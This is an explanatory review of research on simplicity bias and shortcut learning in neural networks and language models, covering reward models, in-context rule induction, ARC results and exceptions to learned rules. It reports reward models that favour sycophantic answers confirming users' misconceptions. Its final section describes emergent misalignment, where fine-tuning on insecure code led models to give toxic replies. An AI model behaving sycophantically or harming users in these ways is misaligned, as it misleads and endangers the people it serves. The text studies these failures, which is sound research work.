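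A network can rely on the simple feature even when a complex one predicts better. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still gave 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings.

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability continuously. Their core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and they made a shortcut more available by increasing its scale in the input. Because the two features were correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent, so they measured reliance beyond that level. This measure runs from −1 to 1, and one trained network scored 0.53. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it too much even if it was less predictive than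 the core feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. The same bias appeared in an image network, which favoured whichever shape covered more pixels when the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both indicated the class.

For language models, how available a feature is depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models such as BERT, T5 and GPT-2 to recognise grammatical sentences. In each of 20 datasets, a shortcut accompanied the intended feature. For example, the intended feature might be agreement between verb and subject, and the shortcut a singular noun just before the verb. They varied the rate of counterexamples, which contained the shortcut without the intended feature,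 from 0% to 50%.

They measured ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values with a classifier that improves as it receives more examples. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits. The easier the intended feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier than the shortcut, T5 learned the right rule with no counterexamples. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature when no shortcut was present, so their failures came from adopting the wrong rule rather than from being unable to learn the right one.

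In a simpler test with number sequences and a small recurrent network, the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, the network succeeded with counterexamples to the shortcut in only 0.1% of the data. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network failed even with counterexamples in a large share of the data. These results are correlational, and Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that models use a feature because it is easier to extract.

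More pre-training can change which rule a model adopts. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that supported a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. Versions with more pre-training followed the grammatical rule more often, but developing this preference took a great deal of text. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' approach to training by reward and found the same bias.

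### Testing the explanations against each other

An experimenter can test the first explanation by drawing sets of random weights, without any gradient descent, until some sets fit a small training set. If the resulting networks follow the simple rule as often as trained ones do, neither learning order nor starvation is needed to explain the bias. The test is practical only with small networks and few examples, because random weights almost never fit a large dataset.

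Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks with 32 binary inputs to compute an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, the parity of four others. The networks computed both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. To test the effect of order, they trained the hard feature first, which reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

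Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement. A network can compute a parity in several ways, so Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variation due to any pattern of the four inputs. With this count, the gap disappeared when the network learned the hard feature first, but remained large when it learned both together. *Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up, also concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference. Some image networks with connections that skip layers were exceptions to the pattern, representing shape more strongly than colour although they learned colour faster. This evidence is indirect, because the networks had to report both features rather than choose between rules.

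If starvation is the cause, a network should learn the neglected feature once the easy one leaves errors that nothing else can remove. Shah and colleagues' noisy feature left 5% of cases unexplained, and the networks still ignored the perfect features. However, their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the leftover cases. Memorising removes the gradient as effectively as a second feature would, so starvation could still explain the result.

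Paren ran a similar competition in which memorisation was possible in one condition and impossible in the other. Five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time, and one strong feature always matched it. Each feature was a parity over about half the bits in its own string, so a longer string made the feature harder to extract. With 8,000 training examples, both a transformer and a fully connected network, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, fitted about 99.9% of the training set. Neither learned to use a 14-bit strong feature, and in most settings both failed when the strong feature had 10 or more bits.

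Paren then drew new examples at every step, so that the networks could not memorise any. The fully connected network improved throughout, as starvation predicts, although new examples also contain more information. The transformer often did worse. It still failed to find the strong feature without an easy way to reduce the error, so starvation can't fully explain its failure. The three causes are compatible, and no experiment described here isolates one of them completely.

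### More data can change the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one rule to another. They treat learning as compression. The cost of a rule is the number of bits L needed to describe it, plus the extra bits D it needs on average to encode each of the N training labels, compared with perfect knowledge of the label probabilities:

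$$\text{cost} = L + N \cdot D$$

With few examples, the simple rule has the lower total because its description is shorter. The complex rule has the lower total once the number of examples, N, exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D, because its greater accuracy then outweighs its longer description.

The office assistant example shows how large that number can be. A model that declines with 99% probability whenever A and B hold, and ignores emergencies, needs about 0.081 extra bits for each such request. These make up 2% of all requests, so the average is 0.0016 extra bits per request. If describing the exception takes 100 more bits, the full rule gives a shorter total description after about 62,000 requests, which contain only about twelve relevant emergencies.

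Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the label, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on colour when training sets were small and on shape when they were larger. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden change. The test is also not fully independent of the networks' behaviour, because the researchers estimated each rule's description length from how quickly networks learned it.

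More data also requires more training. Paren's transformers had to learn a parity over an 18-bit string. With 10,000 training steps, they reached 75.7% test accuracy from 8,000 examples but only 50.1% from 80,000. With 100,000 steps, they reached 100% from 80,000 examples.

### Length and agreement in reward models

The same problem arises with reward models, which are language models that developers adapt to score responses. Developers show people two responses to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the model to predict the choice. If the responses receive scores r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

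$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The scores then serve as rewards for training a chat assistant. The data do not record why someone chose a response, so instead of quality, the scores can reflect any feature that is more common among preferred responses.

Some of these features are trivial to extract. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures biases towards length, multiple paragraphs, words repeated from the request, exclamation marks and bold text. Detecting any of these features requires only counting, whereas judging whether an answer is correct requires knowledge of the subject. The paper's method adjusts the reward model during scoring instead of retraining it.

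Length is partly a legitimate sign of quality, though, because a more detailed answer is often better. Work reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that scores rise with length when the added text contains real information, and that the relationship flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing the whole correlation between length and reward would therefore penalise some answers that deserved their scores. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends checking how well a baseline does without the intended features. For reward models, that baseline could be a program that always prefers the longer response. If it predicts human choices almost as well as the reward model, the reward model's high accuracy on those choices is weak evidence that it has learned to judge quality.

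A bias towards agreeing with the user is a more serious problem, because it can lead a reward model to reward false statements. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, each on questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. This excluded cases where the model didn't know the answer. All five still showed a statistically significant bias towards the user's suggestion, although the four newer models did much better than the oldest. Simple linear corrections to the models' internal activity are not enough to remove this bias, because the signal for agreement overlaps with the signal for reward.

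*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested reward models on prompts that contain a user's misconception. For each prompt, it compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for a significant portion of the prompts, across several datasets and types of reward model, so an assistant trained on those rewards would learn to confirm the error.

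The bias can also come from the labels. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, making the phrase a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred response. An ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate of the methods compared, particularly when much of the data was contaminated. This model had followed its training objective, since the phrase did predict the labels.

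*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) found a less deliberate case. Its reward model combines scores for named behaviours, each with its own coefficient. The training preferences came from Gemma, a language model following the constitution written for another model, Claude. A constitution is a developer's written description of how its model should behave, and this one explicitly discourages sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. The fitted coefficient for sycophancy was still positive. Because sycophancy had its own score, difficulty in extracting it can hardly explain the result. The preferences must have favoured sycophancy or something correlated with it.

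A coefficient tied to a named behaviour is easy to correct, but this only works for behaviours that someone thought to list. The paper also reports a version in which undesirable behaviours could not receive positive coefficients, and its other results stayed similar. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can also strengthen others, because it redirects the pressure of training towards them. It cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which an assistant trained to exploit only length or only agreement became worse on both. Developers should therefore measure the other biases again after each correction. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest adding comparisons in which the longer or more agreeable response is the worse one, and more of them where quality is hard to judge.

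### When the simplest rule is the right one

Simplicity bias is also a large part of why networks generalise. In one of Paren's experiments, the label was the parity of eight bits in a 16-bit string. Both types of network learned it perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings. Memorising the examples would have fitted the training set equally well. Parity is hard to find by gradient descent, but it is far simpler than a list of 8,000 unrelated answers.

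The bias also helps when some labels are wrong. When Paren made some labels incorrect, transformers were more likely than fully connected networks to learn the underlying parity instead of memorising the errors. The tradeoff was that transformers had more difficulty learning long parities. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain all of the difference in results.

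Marty and colleagues built a case in which the shortcut was more complex than the intended rule. They added watermarks to images of digits. The watermarks predicted the labels better than the digits did, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. The networks relied on the digits most when trained on a medium amount of data. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which would fail to predict the labels of images from a new source. Limiting the data would have kept the intended rule, but a developer would have to know about the watermarks to choose the right limit.

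Simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks can perform worse on one group, despite balanced data, because that group's examples are more complex for the network to classify.

Simplicity bias has both effects on the personal-records rule. It makes the assistant less likely to memorise the names of everyone whose requests it should have declined in training, because the list would be long. It also favours "decline if A and B" over the full rule, which includes an exception for emergencies.

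## How well do language models infer rules from examples in a prompt?

A language model can infer a rule from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it replies, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a developer could paste in twenty old office requests, each marked "decline" or "answer", and add a new one for the model to mark. The examples change the model's internal activity as it works out the next word, but only while they are in the prompt.

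The weights don't change when a model infers a rule from a prompt, so a measure such as leap doesn't directly predict which rules will be difficult. Psychologists have given people much the same task since the 1950s, and researchers now apply the psychologists' measure of difficulty to language models.

### How people learn categories

*Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, 1961) used eight items, each black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. Each category contained four of the eight. The 70 possible categories fall into six logical types if it doesn't matter which feature plays which role. The table gives an example of each type, writing A for black, B for square and C for large. Length is the total number of times features appear in the shortest formula, counting repeats.

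| Type | Example of a category | Shortest formula | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Everything black | A | 1 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | (A and B) or (not A and not B) | 4 |
| III | Small black items and large triangles | (A and not C) or (C and not B) | 4 |
| IV | At least two of black, triangular and small | (A and (not B or not C)) or (not B and not C) | 5 |
| V | Everything black except the large square, plus the large white square | (A and (not B or not C)) or (not A and B and C) | 6 |
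| VI | An odd number of black, square and large | (A and ((B and C) or (not B and not C))) or (not A and ((B and not C) or (not B and C))) | 10 |

Types III, IV and V each include every black item except the large black square, plus one white item. People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same speed. They took longest to learn Type VI, which is parity with three features.

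*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) tested a much larger set of categories, with two, three or four members and three or four features. Participants had to recognise species of amoeba by features such as the shape and size of their nuclei. The length of the shortest formula for a species, which Feldman called its Boolean complexity, predicted how hard that species was to learn.

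Type II shows how to find that length. Its members are the large black square, the small black square, the large white triangle and the small white triangle, which takes twelve properties to list. Size can be dropped because black squares and white triangles belong whether they are large or small. That leaves "black and square, or white and triangular", which has a length of 4. The same procedure reduces the twelve properties of Type I to one. In Type VI, no two members differ in only one feature, so no feature can be dropped, and regrouping the terms only reduces the length to 10.

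The published formula lengths for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the human order of difficulty exactly. But Types III and IV have shorter formulas, shown in the table, and these make Type III equal in length to Type II, which people find easier. Length therefore predicts human difficulty well but not perfectly. Leap would reverse the order, since Type II has leap 2 and Types III to V have leap 1. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with the study, Chater (2000) also asked how far the result would extend beyond Boolean categories.

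### Formula length and model accuracy

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) ran a similar test on language models. Their prompts used an invented word, "bnik". In a typical example, there were 15 apples, Alice had 10 of them, and she therefore had bnik of the apples. Each prompt contained ten positive and ten negative examples, followed by a new case for the model to label.

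They counted the operators in a rule, such as "greater than" or "and", whereas Feldman had counted features. "Less than 5" is $x < 5$, which has one operator. "Between 5 and 10" is $(x > 5) \land (10 > x)$, which has three operators, because the "and" joining the two comparisons also counts. They drew 18 rules at random for each number of operators from one to five, and tested every rule on 500 cases where the answer was yes and 500 where it was no.

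All four models did worse on longer rules. Average accuracy fell from 90% with one operator to 74% with five for Qwen2-72B, and from 83% to 66% for the smaller Gemma 2-9B. The correlations between rule length and average accuracy ranged from −0.85 to −0.96. However, each correlation was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Averaging also hides how much accuracy varied among rules of the same length.

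Wang and colleagues discarded any rule that was almost identical in effect to a shorter one. For instance, "more than 5, but not 7" differs from "more than 5" only at 7, so accuracy would barely distinguish the two. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed rules with rare exceptions, such as those resembling "decline if A and B, unless C" when C is rare.

### When the examples fit two rules

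Lower accuracy on long rules could mean that models prefer short ones, or only that they make more mistakes with long ones. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested the preference directly. They gave GPT-4 strings of five, six or seven bits, each with a label. In some prompts, two rules fitted every example: copy the first bit, or take the majority of three particular bits. The two rules gave different labels for the final string. Across 50 prompts, GPT-4's answers mostly matched the first bit.

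In other prompts, the majority rule fitted the examples and copying the first bit did not. GPT-4's answers then agreed more with the majority rule, which Deora and colleagues take as evidence that it can switch to a complex rule when it has to. But as they describe these prompts, every label, including the correct answer for the final string, was the opposite of the string's first bit, so GPT-4 could have answered correctly by flipping that bit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 prefers simple rules than that it learned the majority rule.

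They explain the preference in Bayesian terms. With seven bits, there are 7 rules that copy a bit and 35 that take the majority of three. A learner that considers the two families equally likely divides half its belief among the 7 copying rules and half among the 35 majority rules, so each copying rule starts with a probability of 1/14 and each majority rule with 1/70. If one rule from each family fits the examples, the copying rule is five times as probable. The learner doesn't need a built-in preference for simplicity, because complex families contain more rules and each rule gets a smaller share of the probability.

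A model can prefer a simpler rule only if it considers simple rules at all. Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on two kinds of sequence, one in which each symbol depended on the symbol before it and one in which it depended on the three before it. Models trained on both kinds identified which kind they had been given and predicted accordingly. Models trained only on the complex kind kept using three-symbol statistics even when one symbol was enough. So the preference for simpler rules seems to come at least partly from training on a mix of simple and complex tasks, which the training text of large language models certainly contains.

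The variety of training tasks also affects whether a model infers a rule or recalls one. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on a fixed number of tasks and then tested them on new ones. Models trained on few tasks treated each prompt as one of those tasks, while models trained on many worked out new tasks from the examples. Models trained on an intermediate number first learned to work out new tasks, but lost this ability with further training because memorising the training tasks fitted the data better. Wurgaft and colleagues could predict these changes from a tradeoff between a strategy's fit to the data and its complexity, much like the tradeoff behind simplicity bias in training.

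### People and models on 112 rules

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) compared models with people on the same sequences of examples. Both had to work out which objects an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", described. The objects varied in size, colour and shape, and were shown in 25 sets of one to five. After each set, the learner received the correct labels. For 34 of the 112 rules, the label depended only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small", while for the other 78 it could depend on the rest of the set, as in "the same shape as a yellow object".

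The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when learners had the most evidence.

| Learner | 34 rules about single objects | 78 rules about objects in a set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

On the first kind of rule, both models did better than the average person. Loo and colleagues also compared Gemma 7B's answers with people's object by object, because an accurate model may not make the same mistakes as people. After fine-tuning on human answers, the model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's responses to new sequences, more than a program that searches through logical formulas did. After fine-tuning on the correct answers instead, it was more accurate but accounted for only 57.6%.

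Loo and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to state its rule as well as label the objects. Accuracy on the 34 simpler rules fell to 93.4%, still about the human level. The stated rules agreed with GPT-4's labels 96.3% of the time, so GPT-4 probably did not make them up afterwards. Only 15 of its 34 final rules were equivalent to the true one, compared with 28 for the program that searches through formulas.

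Many of the stated rules read like lists of earlier examples. For "circle xor blue", GPT-4 proposed circles that were large and green or medium and yellow, which fit 71% of the labels it had received. None of its answers were close to correct for the three XOR rules that Loo and colleagues list. It also stated none of the 78 rules about sets correctly, and instead combined features of objects that had been positive. Adding a clause for each new positive object can keep accuracy high for a while, because the number of combinations of size, colour and shape is limited. This would be much less useful for office requests, where almost every new case differs from the earlier ones.

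Nor was GPT-4 equally good at rules of equal length. The five rules below each combine two features with a single "and" or "or".

| True rule | Rule GPT-4 stated at the end | Labels it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Small and blue | Small and blue, with every shape listed | 100% |
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% |
| Blue or green | Green, or a blue triangle or rectangle | 95% |
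| Circle and blue | Large and blue | 85% |
| Blue or small | A small triangle or rectangle | 70% |

GPT-4 saw only one sequence per rule, so an unhelpful sample of objects may explain some of these differences. People may also rely on long lists of features without realising it. Loo and colleagues had no human rules to compare with GPT-4's, because the participants' descriptions in the original study were too vague.

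### Right answers from unintended rules

Researchers often use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, to test rule induction in newer systems, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The usual score depends only on whether the final grid is correct.

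Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also collected the rules given with the answers. They used 480 simpler tasks in the ARC format, each built around a concept such as "inside" or "above". OpenAI's model o3 produced the correct grid in 75.6% of the tasks when it could run Python code, and people did so in 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

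In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least frequent values, sorting them in ascending order and returning the second smallest. The values are the digits that encode the colours in the text version of the task, and their order was not meant to matter. The rule happened to fit every example and give the correct answer, but swapping the digits that stand for red and blue could make it fail without changing the picture's structure.

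The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw pictures while the models received digits. People might also have noticed patterns in the digits if they had seen them. In addition, for about 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Still, a correct grid is not enough to establish which rule produced it.

A model can also find the intended rule and still produce an incorrect grid. When the same models received the tasks as images, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. When it found the rule but couldn't apply it, it had often misjudged the size of the grid. These models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test later ones.

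### Which wrong rules do models infer?

Wrong answers can reveal more than right ones about the rule a solver used, because many rules lead to the right answer but few lead to a particular wrong one. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reconstructed rules from errors on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the benchmark. For each wrong grid, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the task, and the researchers kept an edited program only if running it gave exactly that wrong grid. They found a matching program for 49.1% of the human errors they analysed and for 51.5% to 62.8% of the errors, depending on the model configuration.

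One task requires colouring every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. The most common human error matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Among human rules that fitted only some of the examples in the 400 tasks with handwritten solutions, 41.0% fitted the first example or first few examples and none after that. People may have settled on a rule early and not checked it against the later examples.

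The reconstructed rules were also simpler than the correct ones. The method's edits can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct grids as a control. The table shows how much shorter the programs behind models' errors were than the control programs, and how often the error came from using the wrong feature. GPT-OSS-120B has three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

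| Model | Accuracy | Shorter than control programs by | Errors from the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 29.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 11.9% | 63.7% |

With the same weights, the model was less likely to settle on an oversimplified rule when it reasoned more. So the preference for simple rules depends partly on how long a model searches, not only on what it learned in training. The model made far fewer errors overall, though a larger share of them came from using the wrong feature.

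A few of the reconstructed programs, 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, fitted every example but gave the wrong grid for the test. The examples arguably support such a rule as well as they support the intended one, and longer reasoning about them would not necessarily correct it. These findings apply only to the roughly half of errors that the method could reproduce, and the model may have reached the same grid in a different way from the program.

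### ARC scores in 2026

ARC scores have risen quickly. The best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and a preview of o3 then reached 88% on a different test set. By October 2026, according to LeGris and colleagues, the most capable models were close to the maximum. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder successor, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% on it in July 2026. OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The best models can infer many complicated rules from a few examples, so GPT-4's failures on two-feature rules should not be generalised to them.

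But a score of 95% is an average over tasks that nobody matched for length. If one task in ten had a particular logical form and every error fell on those tasks, accuracy on that form would be only 50%. The score may also depend on how the grids are written. Beger and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which models appeared overfitted to the standard digits of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

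To test whether equally long rules are equally easy to infer, the rules compared should be otherwise similar. *Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025) compared "more than" with "less than" a given fraction, again using twenty labelled examples per prompt. When the fraction was one half, OLMo-2-32B scored 90.6% on "more than" and 44.2% on "less than". Random guessing would score 50%, so the model may sometimes have inferred the opposite rule. The gap was smaller for K2-65B, which scored 92.8% on "more than" and 78.4% on "less than".

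Wang suggests that "less than" contains a hidden negation, which would make it the longer rule. People also take more time to process such expressions. If Wang is right, the length of a rule depends on which operations are easy for the learner, and the formula alone does not determine it. Newer models may well have closed this gap, but a high ARC score wouldn't show whether they have.

Wang also replaced the unknown quantity with the rule, asking whether Alice had less than half of the boxes. OLMo-2-32B then scored 92.2% on "more than" and 90.2% on "less than". It could apply both rules almost equally well, so nearly all of the difference came from inferring them. For rules this simple, a developer would do better to write the rule into the prompt than to rely on examples of past decisions.

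## Why are conditions and exceptions hard to learn?

Developers also want models to follow rules that aren't stated in the prompt. A model has to learn these rules in training, and teaching a behaviour is often easier than teaching its limits.

A rule has a scope (the cases it applies to) and an action (what to do in those cases). In the personal-records rule, the action is to decline, and "A and B, unless C" describes the scope. An assistant can be able to decline and still get the scope wrong, by declining too often or too rarely. Every example of a refusal demonstrates the action, but only cases near the edge of the scope show where it ends, and exceptions are often the rarest of these.

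### Memorising cases or extending the rule

The emergency exception applies to one request in 5,000, so 15,000 training requests contain about three such emergencies, among roughly 300 requests in which unauthorised people seek personal records. A network can ignore the three emergencies and lose very little training accuracy. It can also memorise them, for instance by reacting to the names they contain, or it can learn the clause "unless C".

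Memorising a few exceptions takes surprisingly little information. There are about 4.5 million ways to pick 3 cases out of 300, so identifying the right 3 takes about 22 bits. If the clause that describes the exceptions takes 100 bits, as in the earlier compression example, a list of exceptions stays shorter than the clause until the data contain about a dozen of them. These numbers are only a rough guide, because networks don't literally store lists. Even a short list, though, doesn't help with new exceptions, such as the next emergency.

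### Transitive inference with exceptions

*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) introduces a task that requires both a general rule and an exception. It builds on transitive inference, an old psychological test in which the learner is shown that A beats B, B beats C and so on down a list, and then judges pairs it has never seen, such as B and E. The new version adds one result that contradicts the order. With nine items, A to I, the learner sees the eight neighbouring pairs and also that F beats D. Since D beats E and E beats F, these three items form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors.

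A good learner should memorise the loop and keep the order everywhere else. It should conclude that A beats C, which both come before the loop, and that B beats H, which comes after it. The loop means that the second conclusion doesn't strictly follow, so Cheng and Lippl looked at starting hands in Texas Hold'em poker, where such loops occur, and found that conclusions of this kind were usually correct.

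Cheng and Lippl analyse a simplified network in which the hidden weights stay random and training adjusts only the output weights, with a penalty on large ones. They prove that such a network assigns each item a rank. For a new pair, its output is the difference between the two ranks. For a pair in the training set, it can add a correction specific to that pair, which is how it memorises the exception.

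The balance between ranks and corrections depends on a number α, which measures how strongly the hidden layer mixes the two items. When α is 0, the layer represents each item separately and the network can only rank. When α is 1, every pair has its own representation, so the network works as a lookup table and has no answer for new pairs. A common type of network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. If the penalty on large weights is negligible, the formula gives these ranks:

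| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

When α is 0, the network keeps the order outside the loop but ranks D, E and F equally, so it has not learned the exception. It memorises the loop at both 0.15 and 0.5. At 0.15 it still ranks C above G, but at 0.5 it ranks G above C, although neither item is part of the exception. According to the formula, this reversal happens once α exceeds one third.

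The damage spreads to other pairs because the network learns "F beats D" partly by memorising it and partly by raising F and lowering D. Lowering D also lowers C, since training sets only the gap between them, and raising F raises G in the same way. A higher α makes corrections to individual pairs easier to learn relative to ranks, so training leaves the ranking more distorted and corrects the trained pairs one by one. It can't correct the pair C and G, because that pair isn't in the training set.

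Penalising large weights, a standard way to improve generalisation, makes performance worse here. A strong enough penalty makes the network reverse C and G even when α is 0.15. It also weakens the corrections, and the network gets "D beats E" and "E beats F" wrong before any other trained pairs, while still getting the exception right. Adding items before and after the loop greatly narrows the range of settings that work, while lengthening the loop has a much weaker effect. Without an exception, the same networks never reverse a pair when α is below 1.

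### The same task in language models

Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four small language models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, to predict winners among invented sports teams, real baseball teams and poker hands. They repeated the team experiments with 100 random orders and the poker experiments with 50. When the order had no exception, the models generally predicted the winners of new pairs better than chance.

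When there was an exception, the models were usually still above chance for pairs on the same side of the loop. Their accuracy on pairs across the loop varied widely, and some models fell below 50%, which means they had learned the wrong order for those pairs rather than guessing. As the theory predicts, accuracy was lower on D–E and E–F than on the exception, and only those two loop pairs ever fell below chance.

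Cheng and Lippl's results agreed most closely with the theory when they trained only the final layer of the language models. The theory describes nearly this situation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the similar errors under full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small addition to the weights, gave worse results, and changing the size of the addition did not have the effects the theory predicts for its penalty. Cheng and Lippl also used typical training settings without searching for the best ones. Better-tuned or larger models might well handle exceptions more reliably.

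Similarly, training the office assistant on a few emergencies might weaken its refusals of requests that merely sound urgent. The experiment doesn't test this, because its exception is a single pair of items rather than a feature many requests can share. But it does suggest that developers should test ordinary cases similar to an exception as well as the exception itself.

### Testing a condition and choosing an action

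A model might also get a condition wrong because it cannot separate testing the condition from acting on it. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for these two steps inside models. The prompt contained the rule 'output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise', eight worked examples and a new number.

They used activation patching, which copies the internal state of a model at one layer from one prompt into a run on another prompt. If the answer changes, the copied state carried something the answer depends on. To find out what it carried, they swapped the two words in the rule, so that the condition and the answer no longer went together:

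| Prompt | Number | Condition | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 7 | True | Dog |
| Swapped rule | 7 | True | Cat |
| Swapped rule | 3 | False | Dog |

Suppose we insert a state from the swapped prompt with the number 3 into the model while it processes the original prompt. If the state carries "false", the model applies the original prompt's rule and answers "cat". If the state carries the word "dog", the model answers "dog". With the number 7, the model answers "dog" if the state carries "true" and "cat" if it carries the word "cat".

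In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, states copied at layers 20 to 22 almost always carried information about whether the condition was true. States copied from layer 23 on carried the answer word. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 model-language combinations met the criterion they had set in advance for a separate test of the condition. In Gemma-3-4B, the pattern also held for other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, and when the answers were "block" and "allow".

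The choice of action was less reusable. Thavarasa and Sukumar found a direction in each model's internal activity that switched the answer between "dog" and "cat" on every test item, but it switched between "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. In Gemma-3-4B, the same direction also worked for "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts, so it seems to depend on the answer words rather than the language of the rule.

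A model can therefore evaluate a simple condition separately from its answer when the prompt states the rule. So if models learn conditions badly in training, the reason is less likely to be that they can't represent them. But the experiment changed no weights, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning would produce the same separation. Thavarasa and Sukumar also did not test compound conditions, such as "A and B, unless C", or models with more than 12 billion weights.

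### Emergent misalignment

A behaviour learned in fine-tuning can spread far beyond the cases in the training data. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful replies to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

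Betley and colleagues did not find the effect after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. The second control matters more here because it also includes insecure code. The models apparently generalized something like "harm the user", which the data no longer supported when the user had a good reason to want the code.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a survey of experts before publication showed the result was highly unexpected. They produced the effect with new datasets, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations.

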